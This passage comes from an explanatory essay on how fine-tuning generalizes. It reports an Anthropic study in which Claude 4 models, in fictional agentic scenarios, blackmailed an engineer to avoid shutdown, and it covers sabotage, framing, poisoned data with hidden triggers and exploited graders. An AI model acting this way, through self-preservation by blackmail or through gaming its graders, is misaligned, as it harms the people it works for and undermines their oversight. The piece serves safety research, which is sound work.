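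This is a problem for anyone who audits data in batches. A developer might fine-tune a small test model on a suspicious batch, see nothing wrong and approve it, although the same batch would do harm as part of the full dataset. Testing a model trained on the full dataset avoids this mistake, but the test still has to include the cue that triggers the harmful behavior, which the developer may not know.

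### Does good behaviour spread as easily as bad?

If training on a few thousand wrong answers about cars can make a model malicious, training on a few thousand good answers about one subject might improve its behavior generally. Anthropic's experience suggests that this depends on what the answers contain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the company's attempts to stop its Claude 4 models from resorting to blackmail. In fictional scenarios where the models worked on their own with tools such as email, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and it had not carried over to these scenarios.

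The researchers first tried training on scenarios similar to the test scenarios. They had Claude generate thousands of scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept the responses in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several versions of this data and measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

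| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action was not enough, even though every example closely resembled the test situation. Adding the reasons for the action helped far more. Conversations in which the model gave advice matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, although the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it.

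The two approaches also differed on a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on the artificial temptations and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those temptations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train directly on a test, because the model stops failing the test while most of the underlying problem remains.

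The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, along with fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had seen something similar in pretraining, where examples of well-behaved AI helped more than removing text about AI.

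One likely reason is that these texts change the character the model adopts in unfamiliar situations. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name. If fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model more likely to act like a villain it learned about in pretraining, stories about admirable AI may make it more likely to act like a better character.

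The quality of the answers mattered more than their subject. As the last step in making the advice data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests instead of about 1%. More varied training data also helped, though less. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations sped up the improvement slightly, even though the model never needed the tools.

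Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed graders, a problem that more varied reinforcement learning might make worse. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and their audits cover a limited set of misbehaviours. The results also come from Anthropic itself and cover only one family of models.

The breadth of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how broadly fine-tuning will change a model, and narrow safety training doesn't ensure broad safety. The insecure code and the advice conversations each covered one kind of task but affected behaviour well beyond it, while tens of millions of tokens about resisting temptation mostly improved behaviour in similar situations. The assistant's implied reasons for its answers may matter more than the breadth of the data. That would also explain why the same insecure code did much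 less harm when a teacher had asked for it.

The hospital could fine-tune its model to refuse questions about fatal overdoses, and the model could then refuse all of a hundred new questions of the same kind. The hospital would learn more about whether the training changed other behavior by asking the model to alter a patient's record to hide a mistake, a kind of request that doesn't appear in the training examples.
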